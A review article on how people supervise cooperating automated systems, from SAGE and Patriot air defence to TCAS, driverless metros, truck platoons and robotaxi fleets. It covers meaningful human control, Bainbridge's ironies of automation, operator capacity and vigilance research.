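# Human supervision of cooperating automated transport and defence systems

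## Machines that act together and the people who supervise them

In cooperative automation, machines exchange data or commands and adjust to one another's actions without waiting for a person. Airliners, metro trains, warships and air defence batteries have worked this way for decades, and automated road vehicles are starting to. People are still responsible for nearly all of these systems. Pilots, control room staff, missile crews and remote assistants watch the machines, and their employers expect them to step in when something goes wrong. Whether they can do so in time and with enough knowledge has been a practical question since the United States switched on its first computerised air defence network in the late 1950s.

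### How machines cooperate

A single automatic machine responds to its own settings and surroundings. To predict what cruise control will do next, for example, a driver needs to know the set speed and the car's current speed. When machines cooperate, one machine's behaviour also depends on that of another, which is often out of sight.

Two airliners on converging paths are the simplest case. Both carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates whether their paths will meet. If a collision threatens, the two units exchange messages to coordinate opposite manoeuvres, because a climb by one aircraft helps only if the other does not climb too. One crew is then told to climb and the other to descend, through instructions called resolution advisories. The air traffic controller has no part in this exchange. The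 US aviation regulator, the FAA, points out that following an advisory can take an aircraft off the clearance its controller gave.

The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability sends radar data from each ship in a group to the others over a line-of-sight link. According to a Pentagon test report, *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, every ship processes the pooled data with identical algorithms, so each has essentially the same display of tracks. A track is an air defence system's record of one detected object, with its position, speed and supposed identity. The developers' own account, *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), explains that the processing weights each measurement by its sensor's accuracy, and that a track can continue when one ship's radar stops receiving updates. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, lists radar aircraft and Marine Corps units among the participants.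 Participants also exchange the results of identification friend or foe (IFF), in which aircraft show that they are friendly by sending a coded answer to a radio question. A ship's combat system can use a shared track to engage a target.

An officer on a ship that shares data with other vessels can see beyond the range of the ship's own radar. However, the officer's display may also contain an error that began on another vessel. Comparing it with a neighbouring ship's display will not reveal the error, because both displays are produced from the same data by the same calculation.

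For road vehicles the standards body SAE International has sorted cooperation into four classes, which *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) sets out in plain terms:

- Status-sharing: a vehicle passes on what it perceives.
- Intent-sharing: a vehicle announces what it plans to do, for instance to turn left at a junction, and the car behind adjusts its speed.
- Agreement-seeking: vehicles trade several messages to work out a joint plan.
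- Prescriptive cooperation: a road operator issues an instruction and the vehicles carry it out, with no need for agreement.

The classes fit older systems reasonably well. Ships that pool radar data share status, TCAS units seek agreement, and an air defence centre that steers a fighter is prescriptive. Joint manoeuvres on the road are more recent. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (2023) dates the first influential papers on protocols for them to 2015 and 2018. In *CoSafe* (2026), a recent prescriptive design, each automated vehicle uploads its position, heading, speed and planned path to a roadside unit. If the unit flags a vehicle as unsafe, it sends that vehicle a safer path without human approval.

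### Supervisory control and the loop

In what engineers call supervisory control, a person sets goals, watches a machine do the work and steps in when needed. The term owes much to Thomas Sheridan, an American engineer who was considering how to control distant spacecraft. Signals take minutes or hours to reach them, so people on the ground cannot steer them directly, and Sheridan proposed dividing control between the ground and onboard computers. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, applied the idea to air defence for the US Army. In their account, the operator works with one computer, which displays information and accepts commands, and that computer directs a second one, which runs the process. The operator sees the process only through the display and does not act on it directly.

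In Sheridan's scheme, as Hawley and colleagues describe it, five jobs remain for the operator: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when conditions are abnormal, and learning from what happened. An air defence operator who once dealt with targets one at a time now manages a pool of weapons against many targets at once.

Sheridan also drew up a ten-level scale of automation. The computer offers no help at the lowest level, and at the highest it acts alone and ignores the operator. At level five it carries out its suggestion only if the operator approves, while at level six it acts unless the operator objects within a limited time. This difference is important for weapons and vehicles because an operator may be too confused, distracted or slow to respond, in which case the computer will act at level six but not at level five.

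A more common shorthand describes the person as in, on or out of the loop. The US Army's Patriot missile system has one in-the-loop mode and one on-the-loop mode. Hawley describes both in *Patriot Wars* (2017), drawing on more than 35 years of work on the system as an engineering psychologist. For cars, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) counts a safety driver as on the loop when the system drives and the human can override it.

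| Position of the person | In transport | In defence |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop: nothing happens until a person approves | A self-driving metro train waits at the platform until its operator presses the start buttons | Patriot in semi-automatic mode holds its fire until an operator authorises it |
| On the loop: the machine acts unless a person stops it | An automated car drives while a safety driver sits ready to take over | Patriot in automatic mode fires unless an operator halts it |
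| Out of the loop: no person can intervene in time | A car brakes by itself in the last moment before a crash | A ship's gun in automatic mode fires at a missile before anyone has had time to judge the target |

Hawley classes an operator who merely approves a target that the program selected as "in the loop". *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defence systems, classes the same operator as "on the loop", arguing that approval becomes a time-limited veto once the system runs at machine speed. The table keeps Hawley's usage, which Bode and Watts also adopt when they describe the steps of a launch.

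The last row of the table also needs a caution. Many short-range guns and missiles reportedly take about six seconds from detection to engagement in automatic mode. The operator is formally on the loop and may abort, but Bode and Watts ask how far anyone can deliberate in six seconds. If the answer is "hardly at all", the weapon's speed leaves the operator out of the loop in practice.

### From SAGE to the robotaxi

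The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then looked into American air defences and found almost none. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's history, the radars stood so far apart that a low-flying bomber could find a clear path to almost every city. Closing the gaps required many radars and a computer to combine their reports as they arrived. Valley's committee tested the idea in September 1950. A radar at Hanscom Field in Massachusetts picked up a passing aircraft, a telephone line carried the data to MIT's experimental Whirlwind computer, and the result appeared on its monitor.

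The network that grew out of this test was the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. At full deployment in 1963 it had hundreds of radars, 24 direction centres and three combat centres, according to MITRE's *The SAGE Story*, and it had cost more than the Manhattan Project. *Sage*, a 1957 paper by three of the system's engineers, Everett, Zraket and Bennington, explains that when an aircraft left one sector, the computer there automatically passed its track to the neighbouring centre so that tracking and interception could continue. The computers also sent guidance to missiles and fighters. According to an account that Pocket republished, the fighter adjusted its own course from the ground data, and the pilot took over only once the bomber came within range of the fighter's radar. The pilot chose a weapon, fired and made an evasive turn, and the autopilot flew the aircraft home.

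Each direction centre still had more than a hundred officers and airmen. Everett and colleagues gave two main reasons for keeping them: people recognised some patterns faster than the computers of the day, and identifying aircraft and committing weapons required human judgement. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* describes how an operator pointed a light gun at the screen to assign an identification number to an aircraft. People made the important decisions using information that the computer selected and displayed. The computer filtered the data for each console, refreshed the display every two and a half seconds and could force urgent items into view. It could also reject an operator's action and show the reason on a small second screen.

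The Air Force built SAGE to defend against a bomber attack that never came, so nobody knows how well its operators would have identified aircraft in a real raid. By 1963, the main threat had shifted from bombers to missiles.

On London's Victoria line, which opened in 1968, coded signals in the track set each train's speed limit, and the train drove itself to the next station. The operator in the cab closed the doors, pressed the start buttons and watched the line ahead. Kobe in Japan opened a driverless line in 1981, and Lille in France opened a driverless metro in 1983. On such lines, a handful of staff look after many trains from a control room, where they can see the whole line, speak to passengers and send someone out when a train fails.

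Air defence crews had meanwhile acquired computers to help direct engagements. The Army's Missile Minder recommended which unit should engage which target and could generate the commands for the air battle automatically if its operators allowed it. The Navy's Aegis system, which links a ship's radar, computers and missiles, went to sea in 1983 on the cruiser USS Ticonderoga. Aegis can run automatically in circumstances its crew chooses beforehand. The crew also identifies doubtful contacts and can stop an engagement. Patriot, fielded in January 1984, had the engagement logic built into the weapon, and the crew's role was to approve or veto engagements. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode at all.

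According to the FAA, the United States mandated version 6.04a of TCAS, a collision avoidance system, in December 1994. This automation changed the pilot's role, because the system chooses the manoeuvre but pilots normally fly it themselves. A pilot can refuse and follow the controller or the view through the window instead, but the other aircraft's crew is already acting on the assumption that both will comply.

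Robotaxis are the newest of these systems. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the general public around Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. Robotaxis navigate mostly with their own sensors and cooperate mainly through the fleet's central systems, which assign their destinations. The SAE standard puts fleet operations in the prescriptive class. When a car sends a request for remote assistance, a person elsewhere can give it advice or permission but does not steer it. The car's software determines when to send a request, and the remote assistant may not know about a situation until the request arrives.

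### Meaningful human control

All of these systems involve a person somewhere, so their owners can truthfully say that they are under human control. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, set out to show how little such a statement may mean. It compared a defence minister's promise that weapons "will always be under human control" with the Ministry of Defence's own 2011 doctrine. According to the doctrine, it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors or "shared information", without recourse to higher, human authority, and this could be entirely legal. Cooperating machines supply shared information, so the doctrine covered an attack on a target that the firing aircraft had not detected itself.

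Article 36 called instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and named three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system proposed the target and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. By this standard, a person does not have enough control if they only set the limits of a mission in advance, or if their weapon makes several attacks that each need separate thought. People soon began using the phrase without "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that the shortened phrase could refer to a single shot or to a weapon system as a whole.

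Philosophers then extended the idea beyond weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) drew on work on free will and moral responsibility. They require that a system's behaviour respond to the reasons of the relevant people, and that responsibility for it be traceable to at least one human being. Researchers on automated driving adopted this account, and *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* warns that people can lose control of a system while remaining technically in the loop or legally liable for it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) finds that the field still lacks methods for directly testing whether drivers and automated cars interact in a way that supports such control.

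Bode and Watts offer something easier to check against a particular event. They compiled a catalogue of 28 air defence systems and examined several shootings of civilian and friendly aircraft, and concluded that an operator needs three things at the moment of use:

1. A working understanding of how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses.
2. Sufficient understanding of the situation.
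3. The capacity to scrutinise the machine's decisions instead of over-trusting them.

They add that the operator should be able to abort the use of force. These four points are the standard for assessing the accidents, experiments and fleets in the following sections. They need some adapting for use outside the military. Stopping a missile ends the danger it poses, but stopping a driverless car on a railway crossing increases the danger, so for vehicles, being able to stop them has to mean being able to bring them to a safe state.

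Bode and Watts derived this standard largely from failures. Their cases show that understanding or scrutiny was missing when crews shot down the wrong aircraft, but not how often it was also missing when nothing happened. Others dispute the standard outright. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots judged that two of the systems in the catalogue, the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, seemed to stay within meaningful human control because they work within tight limits, shoot at munitions and leave room for an override. Bode and Watts object that such an override assumes an operator who knows enough to use it. In their review *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) report that there is no universally accepted definition of meaningful human control.

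### The kinds of evidence

Theories of supervision explain why a person who watches a fast machine should lose track of it, but not how often this happens or how much harm it does. Experiments can measure the effect. In the 2026 driving study, people in a simulator shared or traded the steering with an automated car while it overtook on a two-way road, and the researchers compared what the drivers did with how much control they felt they had. A simulator lets all participants face the same emergency, but they know they can't get hurt, so their vigilance and fear may differ from those of a driver on a real road or a missile crew under attack.

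Accident inquiries cover events with real stakes and often have minute-by-minute records. But they begin only after something has gone wrong, so the many occasions when a supervisor notices an error and corrects it go unreported. Investigators also know the outcome when they judge a supervisor's decisions. After a Patriot battery destroyed an American fighter in 2003, an Army board found that the officer in charge had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch. Hawley, who worked on the Army's review of the human factors, calls this finding an obvious example of hindsight bias.

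Operating records are the best source for rates because they include the uneventful days that inquiries leave out. Airlines, metro operators and robotaxi companies collect most of these records and choose what to count and publish. A company that reports crashes per million miles may not report how often its cars requested help, or how often that help was wrong.

Weapons are the hardest to study. Bode and Watts had to work from press releases, marketing material, think tank reports and the defence press, and they call their entries indicative, not definite. Manufacturers may exaggerate automation to buyers and play it down to the public, and neither they nor defence ministries are likely to announce failed tests. Outsiders seldom see the rules of engagement, which set when a crew may fire and in which mode, and which change with the conflict. They can learn from a published specification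 that a missile battery has an automatic mode, but not whether any crew has ever switched it on.

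## Theory: why supervision should fail when machines are fast and linked

Theorists give several reasons to expect that supervisors of fast, linked machines will fail. Supervisors may have lost the skill to take over, they may have too little time, or too many machines may need them at once. They may also be unable to see the messages the machines have exchanged. Each prediction holds only for systems that fit its assumptions.

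### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) examined operators in process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers often regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator must still do the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails. Automation therefore leaves operators with the hard cases, while removing the easy work and the daily practice that taught them how to handle those cases.

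Bainbridge argued that physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched an automatic controller may perform like a novice when it fails. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while a novice overshoots and the process swings around its target. An expert who is out of practice also struggles to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. The operator needs more skill than usual at this point because something has already gone wrong.

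Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency must also act on very little information about the current situation. Manual operators would sometimes come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for this.

Watching for rare faults is also hard. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can detect the faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes require operators to keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

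If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot confirm in real time that it is following its rules. The person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. But the owner may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, which leaves the supervisor with poor grounds for overruling it. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A missile operator who has seconds to review a computer's choice of target is in much the same position.

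The paper is mostly reasoning, supported by a few studies and by anecdotes, such as one about a plant where the night shift switched to manual control unless managers were present. It gives no failure rates. It also assumes that faults are rare and that a person must deal with them. Where alarms are frequent, operators stay in practice, as Bainbridge acknowledged. Operators of the most reliable systems learn the least from ordinary work, so those systems may need the most spending on training.

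Barry Strauch, formerly of the US National Transportation Safety Board, revisited Bainbridge's argument in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) and judged that the problems remained. Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited Bainbridge. The count measures influence rather than accuracy, but Strauch also points to an early experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automatic one.

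### Levels of automation and their critics

Bainbridge explained what automation does to a supervisor but gave no way to compare designs. Engineers already had Sheridan's ten-level scale, which came from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles. The scale describes how one person and one computer divide up a decision.

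A single number can hide a good deal, because a machine may do all of one part of a job and none of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into four stages, each with its own level:

- acquiring information
- analysing it
- selecting a decision
- carrying out the action

TCAS performs the first three almost alone and leaves the fourth to the pilot. SAGE automated much of the first two and left the important decisions to people. The two systems might receive a similar overall score, even though a TCAS pilot has to obey quickly and a SAGE officer had to exercise good judgment.

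According to Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, too much automation erodes operators' skills, reduces their awareness of the situation and slows their diagnosis of faults, and the machines cope badly with events outside their design. With too little automation, routine work overloads operators when time is short, and their decisions are less consistent. This suggests that designers should look for a level in between.

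Experiments have not shown that intermediate levels of automation are reliably better. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports that, in a simulated control task, performance was significantly worse when people and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. Automating the choice among options reduced workload and improved situation awareness, but hardly improved performance. Kaber later questioned how well such models describe behaviour in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning largely agreed in a reply, and wrote of a "frustrating discrepancy" between the models' predictions and what people observe in real life. They wanted researchers to move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real operating environments face.

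Another objection is that a single scale treats control as something a person loses whenever a machine gains it. Anti-lock brakes are a counterexample, because the computer works the brakes many times a second and the driver can steer better as a result.

The scale has a more basic gap for cooperative automation, because it includes only one computer. Two TCAS units coordinate which aircraft will climb, and no level describes a decision made jointly by a pilot's own equipment and equipment in another aircraft. The scale is still useful for describing who approves and who can veto, but it cannot be used to predict whether a veto will come in time, which depends on the time and distance available.

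### The time limit

For example, trucks in a platoon drive close behind one another to save fuel, and each truck brakes automatically when it receives a radio message that the truck ahead is braking. Suppose two trucks are travelling 10 metres apart at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), and both can brake equally hard. The lead truck brakes to a stop, and the follower starts to brake *t* seconds later.

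Both trucks need the same distance to stop once they start braking, but the follower first covers 25*t* metres at full speed. When both have stopped, the gap is therefore 25*t* metres shorter, however hard they braked.

| Delay before the follower brakes | Gap used up | Result with a 10 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s (a machine) | 2.5 m | 7.5 m left |
| 0.4 s | 10 m | The trucks just touch |
| 1 s (an alert driver) | 25 m | Collision; the gap was 15 m too short |

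A driver who needs more than 0.4 seconds to react cannot prevent a collision at this distance. If both trucks slow by 5 metres per second every second, a follower whose driver reacts after one second hits the lead truck 2.5 seconds after it began to brake, at a speed difference of 5 metres per second, even though the driver is already braking. A driver acting as a backup would take even longer to react, because he or she must first notice that the automatic brake has failed to act.

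The assumption of equal braking favours the machine. If the follower can brake at only 4.5 metres per second squared while the leader brakes at 5, the follower needs almost 7 metres more to stop. That and the 2.5 metres from the machine's delay use up nearly the whole gap. Loading, tyres and worn brakes can easily produce such a difference, so a platoon can fail even when every message arrives on time. Platoon trials can show how drivers behave at these distances, but skill and alertness would not change these calculations.

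In other systems too, a supervisor is a safeguard only if the time needed to notice, judge and act is shorter than the time available. The time needed depends heavily on what the person has to judge. Many short-range air defence weapons reportedly allow six seconds, which may be enough to press an abort button on a prepared signal but is unlikely to be enough to ask another unit whether a track is a friendly aircraft. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, Bainbridge concluded that the response must be automatic and reliable, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot achieve this and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

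### The capacity limit

Many supervisors have more time than this but look after more machines. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate how many robots one person can run from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable threshold. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to put it right (Olsen and Goodrich prefer to speak of interaction effort, since much of the work is mental and hard to time). In the form that most later studies use:

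vehicles per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

A vehicle that runs for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help has a cycle of 630 seconds, and the operator is busy for 30 of them. Dividing 630 by 30 gives 21 vehicles per operator, the same answer as 600 ÷ 30 + 1.

At 21 vehicles the operator never has a free moment. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. By that limit, the operator in the example could handle 14 vehicles. Olsen and Goodrich warned that interaction effort and neglect time can mislead. Interaction effort increases with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember the state of each one. Designers can lengthen neglect time by making a robot slower, which may not help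 get the job done.

Cummings and Mitchell mainly criticised the formula for leaving out waiting. People solve complex problems one at a time, so a second vehicle must wait while the operator helps the first. A vehicle also waits if the operator has not noticed it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added both delays to the interaction time and tested the effect in a simulation in which people supervised four drones attacking air defences. The predicted capacity fell by up to 67%, mostly because operators were slow to notice problems. It still fell by 36% when the drones acted on their own unless the operator vetoed them. In the example above, an average wait of one minute reduces the capacity from 21 vehicles to seven.

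These corrections bring the formula closer to what experimenters have observed. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared simulator studies in which one operator controlled between one and 12 vehicles. Capacity was around four or five vehicles in studies where the operator had to approve mission decisions, and eight to 12 where the machine could act unless the operator objected. The studies used different tasks and mostly relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable, so the numbers indicate a trend rather than a limit. Operators gained capacity partly by making fewer decisions, which is awkward for human control.

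Researchers still use the formula. *FleetScape* (2026) used a version of it to choose fleet sizes for a study of drone pilots. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) offer a replacement that they report is more accurate than the usual models based on neglect time.

A more serious problem for linked machines is that the formula uses averages, so it gives the right workload only if requests arrive at unrelated times. Crandall and Cummings (2007) explicitly assume that the robots perform independent tasks. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person helping ten laboratory robots would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, but adds that such averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times".

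Suppose ten operators supervise 200 vehicles of the kind in the example. The formula allows them 210. On an ordinary day, between nine and ten vehicles need help at any moment, so the operators are very busy but can more or less keep up. Then one cause, such as a failed data link or a closed road, makes all 200 need help at once. Each operator has 20 requests at 30 seconds each, so the queue takes 10 minutes to clear, and the average vehicle waits almost five minutes before anyone looks at it. The formula still allows 210 vehicles because neglect time and interaction time have not changed, but its assumption that vehicles need help independently no longer holds.

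The queue could also last much longer. If the cause persists and each vehicle needs help every two minutes instead of every 10, one operator can handle only five vehicles, and 10 operators only 50. The queue then does not clear until conditions improve. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a surge of this kind in its fleet during a power cut in San Francisco, with "a concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog.

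Hiring enough operators for the peak is expensive and brings back Bainbridge's problem. To clear 200 requests in one minute, the company would need 100 operators, and on ordinary days each would be busy less than 10% of the time. They would spend most of a shift waiting, which is when people are least attentive.

Queueing theory can handle bursts of requests if planners can estimate their size and frequency. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, modelled a remote centre where requests arrive in batches, and calculated how many staff would keep the risk of overload acceptably low. They concluded that such centres were already substantially more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car. In their model, however, each batch comes from a single car, which sends many simulated versions of its situation to different people. The mathematics could also describe a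 burst from many cars, but planners would need to know how often one cause affects the whole fleet, and ordinary days provide little information about that.

### What linking machines adds

A common cause can overload the supervisor of any large fleet, even if its vehicles never communicate. Machines that exchange data create further difficulties, the first of which is that the supervisor does not see their messages. A pilot who receives an instruction to climb sees the result of an exchange between two TCAS units but not the exchange itself. To check the instruction, the pilot would need to know what the other aircraft's unit had transmitted and what its crew was going to do. Designers cannot solve this by displaying every message, because the volume would overwhelm people. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe two displays for assigning missiles to missions. They report that military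 users found the detailed one too much work, while the graphical summary did not give them enough detail to understand the problem fully.

Links between systems can also spread an error and make it look better supported than it is. Suppose that two ships each misidentify one friendly aircraft in 100. If they work independently, both will be wrong about the same aircraft only once in 10,000 times, so an officer has good reason to trust an identification on which they agree. If the second ship takes its identification from the first, both will be wrong once in 100 times, but the officer will see the same agreement.

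Strauch recalls a related argument by Charles Perrow about the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow held that in a complex, tightly coupled system, a small fault or mistake can combine with others in ways that neither operators nor designers expected, and that accidents are a normal outcome. At Three Mile Island, according to Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, hundreds of alarms sounded in a short period, and the operators coped by concentrating on several wrong explanations. Perrow's argument explains how a local error can grow, but does not predict how often it will. Many tightly coupled systems run for years without a serious accident, and engineers can loosen the coupling with buffers, larger gaps or independent sensors.

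Shared software and links also allow many machines to fail together. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2023 incident in which about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked narrow streets. Other traffic can usually get around a single stopped car, but a cluster may trap cars that would otherwise move out of the way. After the San Francisco power cut, a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, and remote assistants who treat each car as a separate request are badly placed to work out the order.

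The last difficulty arises when a supervisor's order reaches only one of the cooperating parties. Suppose TCAS tells one aircraft to climb and another to descend, while a controller who cannot see these instructions tells the first to descend. If the first crew obeys the controller, both aircraft descend. The controller's order might have been sensible without TCAS, because the second aircraft would then have stayed level. When machines are linked, a supervisor can understand the machine being corrected, give it a reasonable order and still cause harm, unless every party learns of the order or the supervisor knows what the others have already agreed to do.

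These difficulties depend on the design of the link. A controller who received every resolution advisory immediately would be less likely to contradict one, and a ship could attach the original source to each identification it shares. But supervisors need time to read the extra information, so it helps less when they have seconds rather than minutes.

### The case against pessimism

Critics of these predictions can reply that a person does not have to control a machine during an emergency if he or she has limited beforehand what it can do. A haulage company can forbid platooning in rain or require a 35-metre gap, which would let a driver who reacts in one second stop 10 metres short of the vehicle ahead. A commander can confine an automatic weapon to a particular area, period and type of target. People can spend hours on such decisions, and Bainbridge thought that people who are not under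 time pressure can be "impressive problem solvers".

Limits set in advance are only as good as the forecast they are based on. A rule for engaging fast-approaching objects may be sensible when most of them are enemy missiles, but dangerous when friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy ones, as they did over Iraq in 2003. Someone must notice the difference and change the rule, so supervision is still necessary, but at a slower pace. Article 36 would not consider such limits sufficient for weapons, because it wants a person to judge each attack. This objection carries much less weight for a truck platoon, where nobody has to choose a target.

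Designers can also give supervisors more time. Bainbridge proposed automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and cheap to stop, and a robotaxi that pulls over and waits for advice follows the same principle. However, Tandon and colleagues describe cars that stopped in traffic lanes and in the way of emergency vehicles. An aircraft cannot stop in flight.

Interfaces and training may also help. A simulator could preserve some skill where operators, like Bainbridge's, cannot practise on the plant, but it cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operators helping automated vehicles past road works, found that people could handle several requests in parallel within certain limits. Its participants were alert and rested, so the result may not hold at the end of a night shift. Hawley and colleagues wrote in 2005 that the air defence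 field lacked a good understanding of what the supervisor's job involved or how to train people for it. If so, the poor results of existing crews may be partly due to poor preparation rather than a fixed human limit.

Automation can also adapt to the operator, taking on more work when the person is busy and handing it back in quiet periods. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan cite experiments in which this improved performance and reduced workload. But they considered bodily signals such as heart activity too unreliable to trigger the change in operations at the time, because readings are noisy and people differ greatly.

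Cooperation can sometimes make supervision easier. If 200 vehicles request the same decision for the same reason, one operator might decide once for the whole fleet, cutting a 10-minute queue to 30 seconds. But a wrong decision would also reach all 200 vehicles, so the operator needs to understand what caused the requests and have a way to test the decision on a few vehicles first.

### Evidence that would decide between them

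The platoon arithmetic relies on human reaction times, which have to be measured by experiment. These should come from people who are not expecting an emergency, since volunteers in a simulator usually know that something is about to happen. Researchers could also test Bainbridge's argument about skill directly, by comparing supervisors who regularly practise manual control with others who only watch. If the first group took over much more successfully, training would be a large part of the solution. If both groups failed equally often, lack of time or information would be the more likely cause.

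Average workload is a poor guide to whether supervisors have enough capacity. The longest waits during the worst hour and the share of requests that have a common cause are more useful. If a fleet kept waits short through several widespread failures, that would be good evidence against the pessimists. Short waits in a fleet that had never had such a failure would be almost no evidence either way.

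The effects of linking are harder to isolate. An accident inquiry can establish which messages the supervisor saw, which orders reached which machine, and whether an error began elsewhere. Measuring how often supervisors catch such errors would also require records of successful interventions and false alarms. Testing the case for advance limits would require counting how often a system stayed within its limits but still did something its supervisors would have refused if asked. Transport companies could collect these figures from their logs, and armed forces could collect them from exercises and combat.

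## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Since the 1940s, researchers have tested parts of this theory on radar watchers, drivers, drone operators and airline pilots. Radar watchers did miss more signals as time went on, and drivers took back control too slowly for vehicles that travel close together. Airline pilots in a simulator often failed to follow a collision avoidance system's instructions in full, whereas theorists mostly warn that people trust machines too much.

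### Watching for rare signals

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why radar operators on British aircraft were missing German submarines. He asked people to watch a clock-like dial whose hand moved in steady steps, and to report the occasional double step. The sessions lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* reports that even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive for that long without making mistakes. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that the decline was robust after the first half hour, which agrees with the limit Bainbridge gave for watching a quiet process.

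Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched for double steps and also pressed buttons when lights flashed. They missed more double steps and responded more slowly to the lights as the session went on, but a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both effects. Control room managers can therefore use breaks and feedback to help staff stay attentive.

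Psychologists still disagree about why watchers come to report fewer signals. A watcher may have become worse at telling signals from the background, or may want stronger evidence before reporting one. False alarms help distinguish these two explanations, because a watcher who demands more evidence also raises fewer false alarms. The watcher may also have looked away or started daydreaming.

In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) tested 99 young adults and found evidence for all three explanations. *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* reports two online experiments, with 102 and 192 participants, that supported only part of this result. Participants judged whether the distance between two marks exceeded a set value. By the last four minutes they were more reluctant to report a signal and their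 attention lapsed more often, but the data did not settle whether they had become worse at seeing the difference. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* also reports evidence of reluctance and lapses, using data from 553 people on another task. In the editorial *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) call the decline in vigilance one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and its explanation a central open problem.

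Why supervisors fail to report a signal matters to control room designers, because a sharper display should help those who can no longer pick out the signal but would do less for those who have stopped looking or who hesitate to raise an alarm.

Rare signals make the problem worse. In an experiment from the 1960s that Klein and Feltmate also describe, people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. The experimenters varied how often this happened, from 2% to 36% of displays. People caught more of the large discs when these were common, and they grew more reluctant to report them over time mainly when the discs were rare. But even at 2%, a large disc appeared about once every 100 seconds. The supervisor of a reliable train or missile system may wait months for a real fault, so these experiments probably understate the difficulty.

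### Accepting the machine's answer

An attentive supervisor may still accept a wrong answer from the machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides automation bias into errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which the person follows an incorrect instruction.

Dunlap (2006) observed the second kind while testing how one operator could command four, six or eight combat drones. The drones proposed a plan and waited for approval, so the operator was formally in the loop and could accept the plan, reject it or submit another. According to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, the operators began accepting the "usually correct proposals" automatically. At higher levels of automation, they attacked more objects that were not targets.

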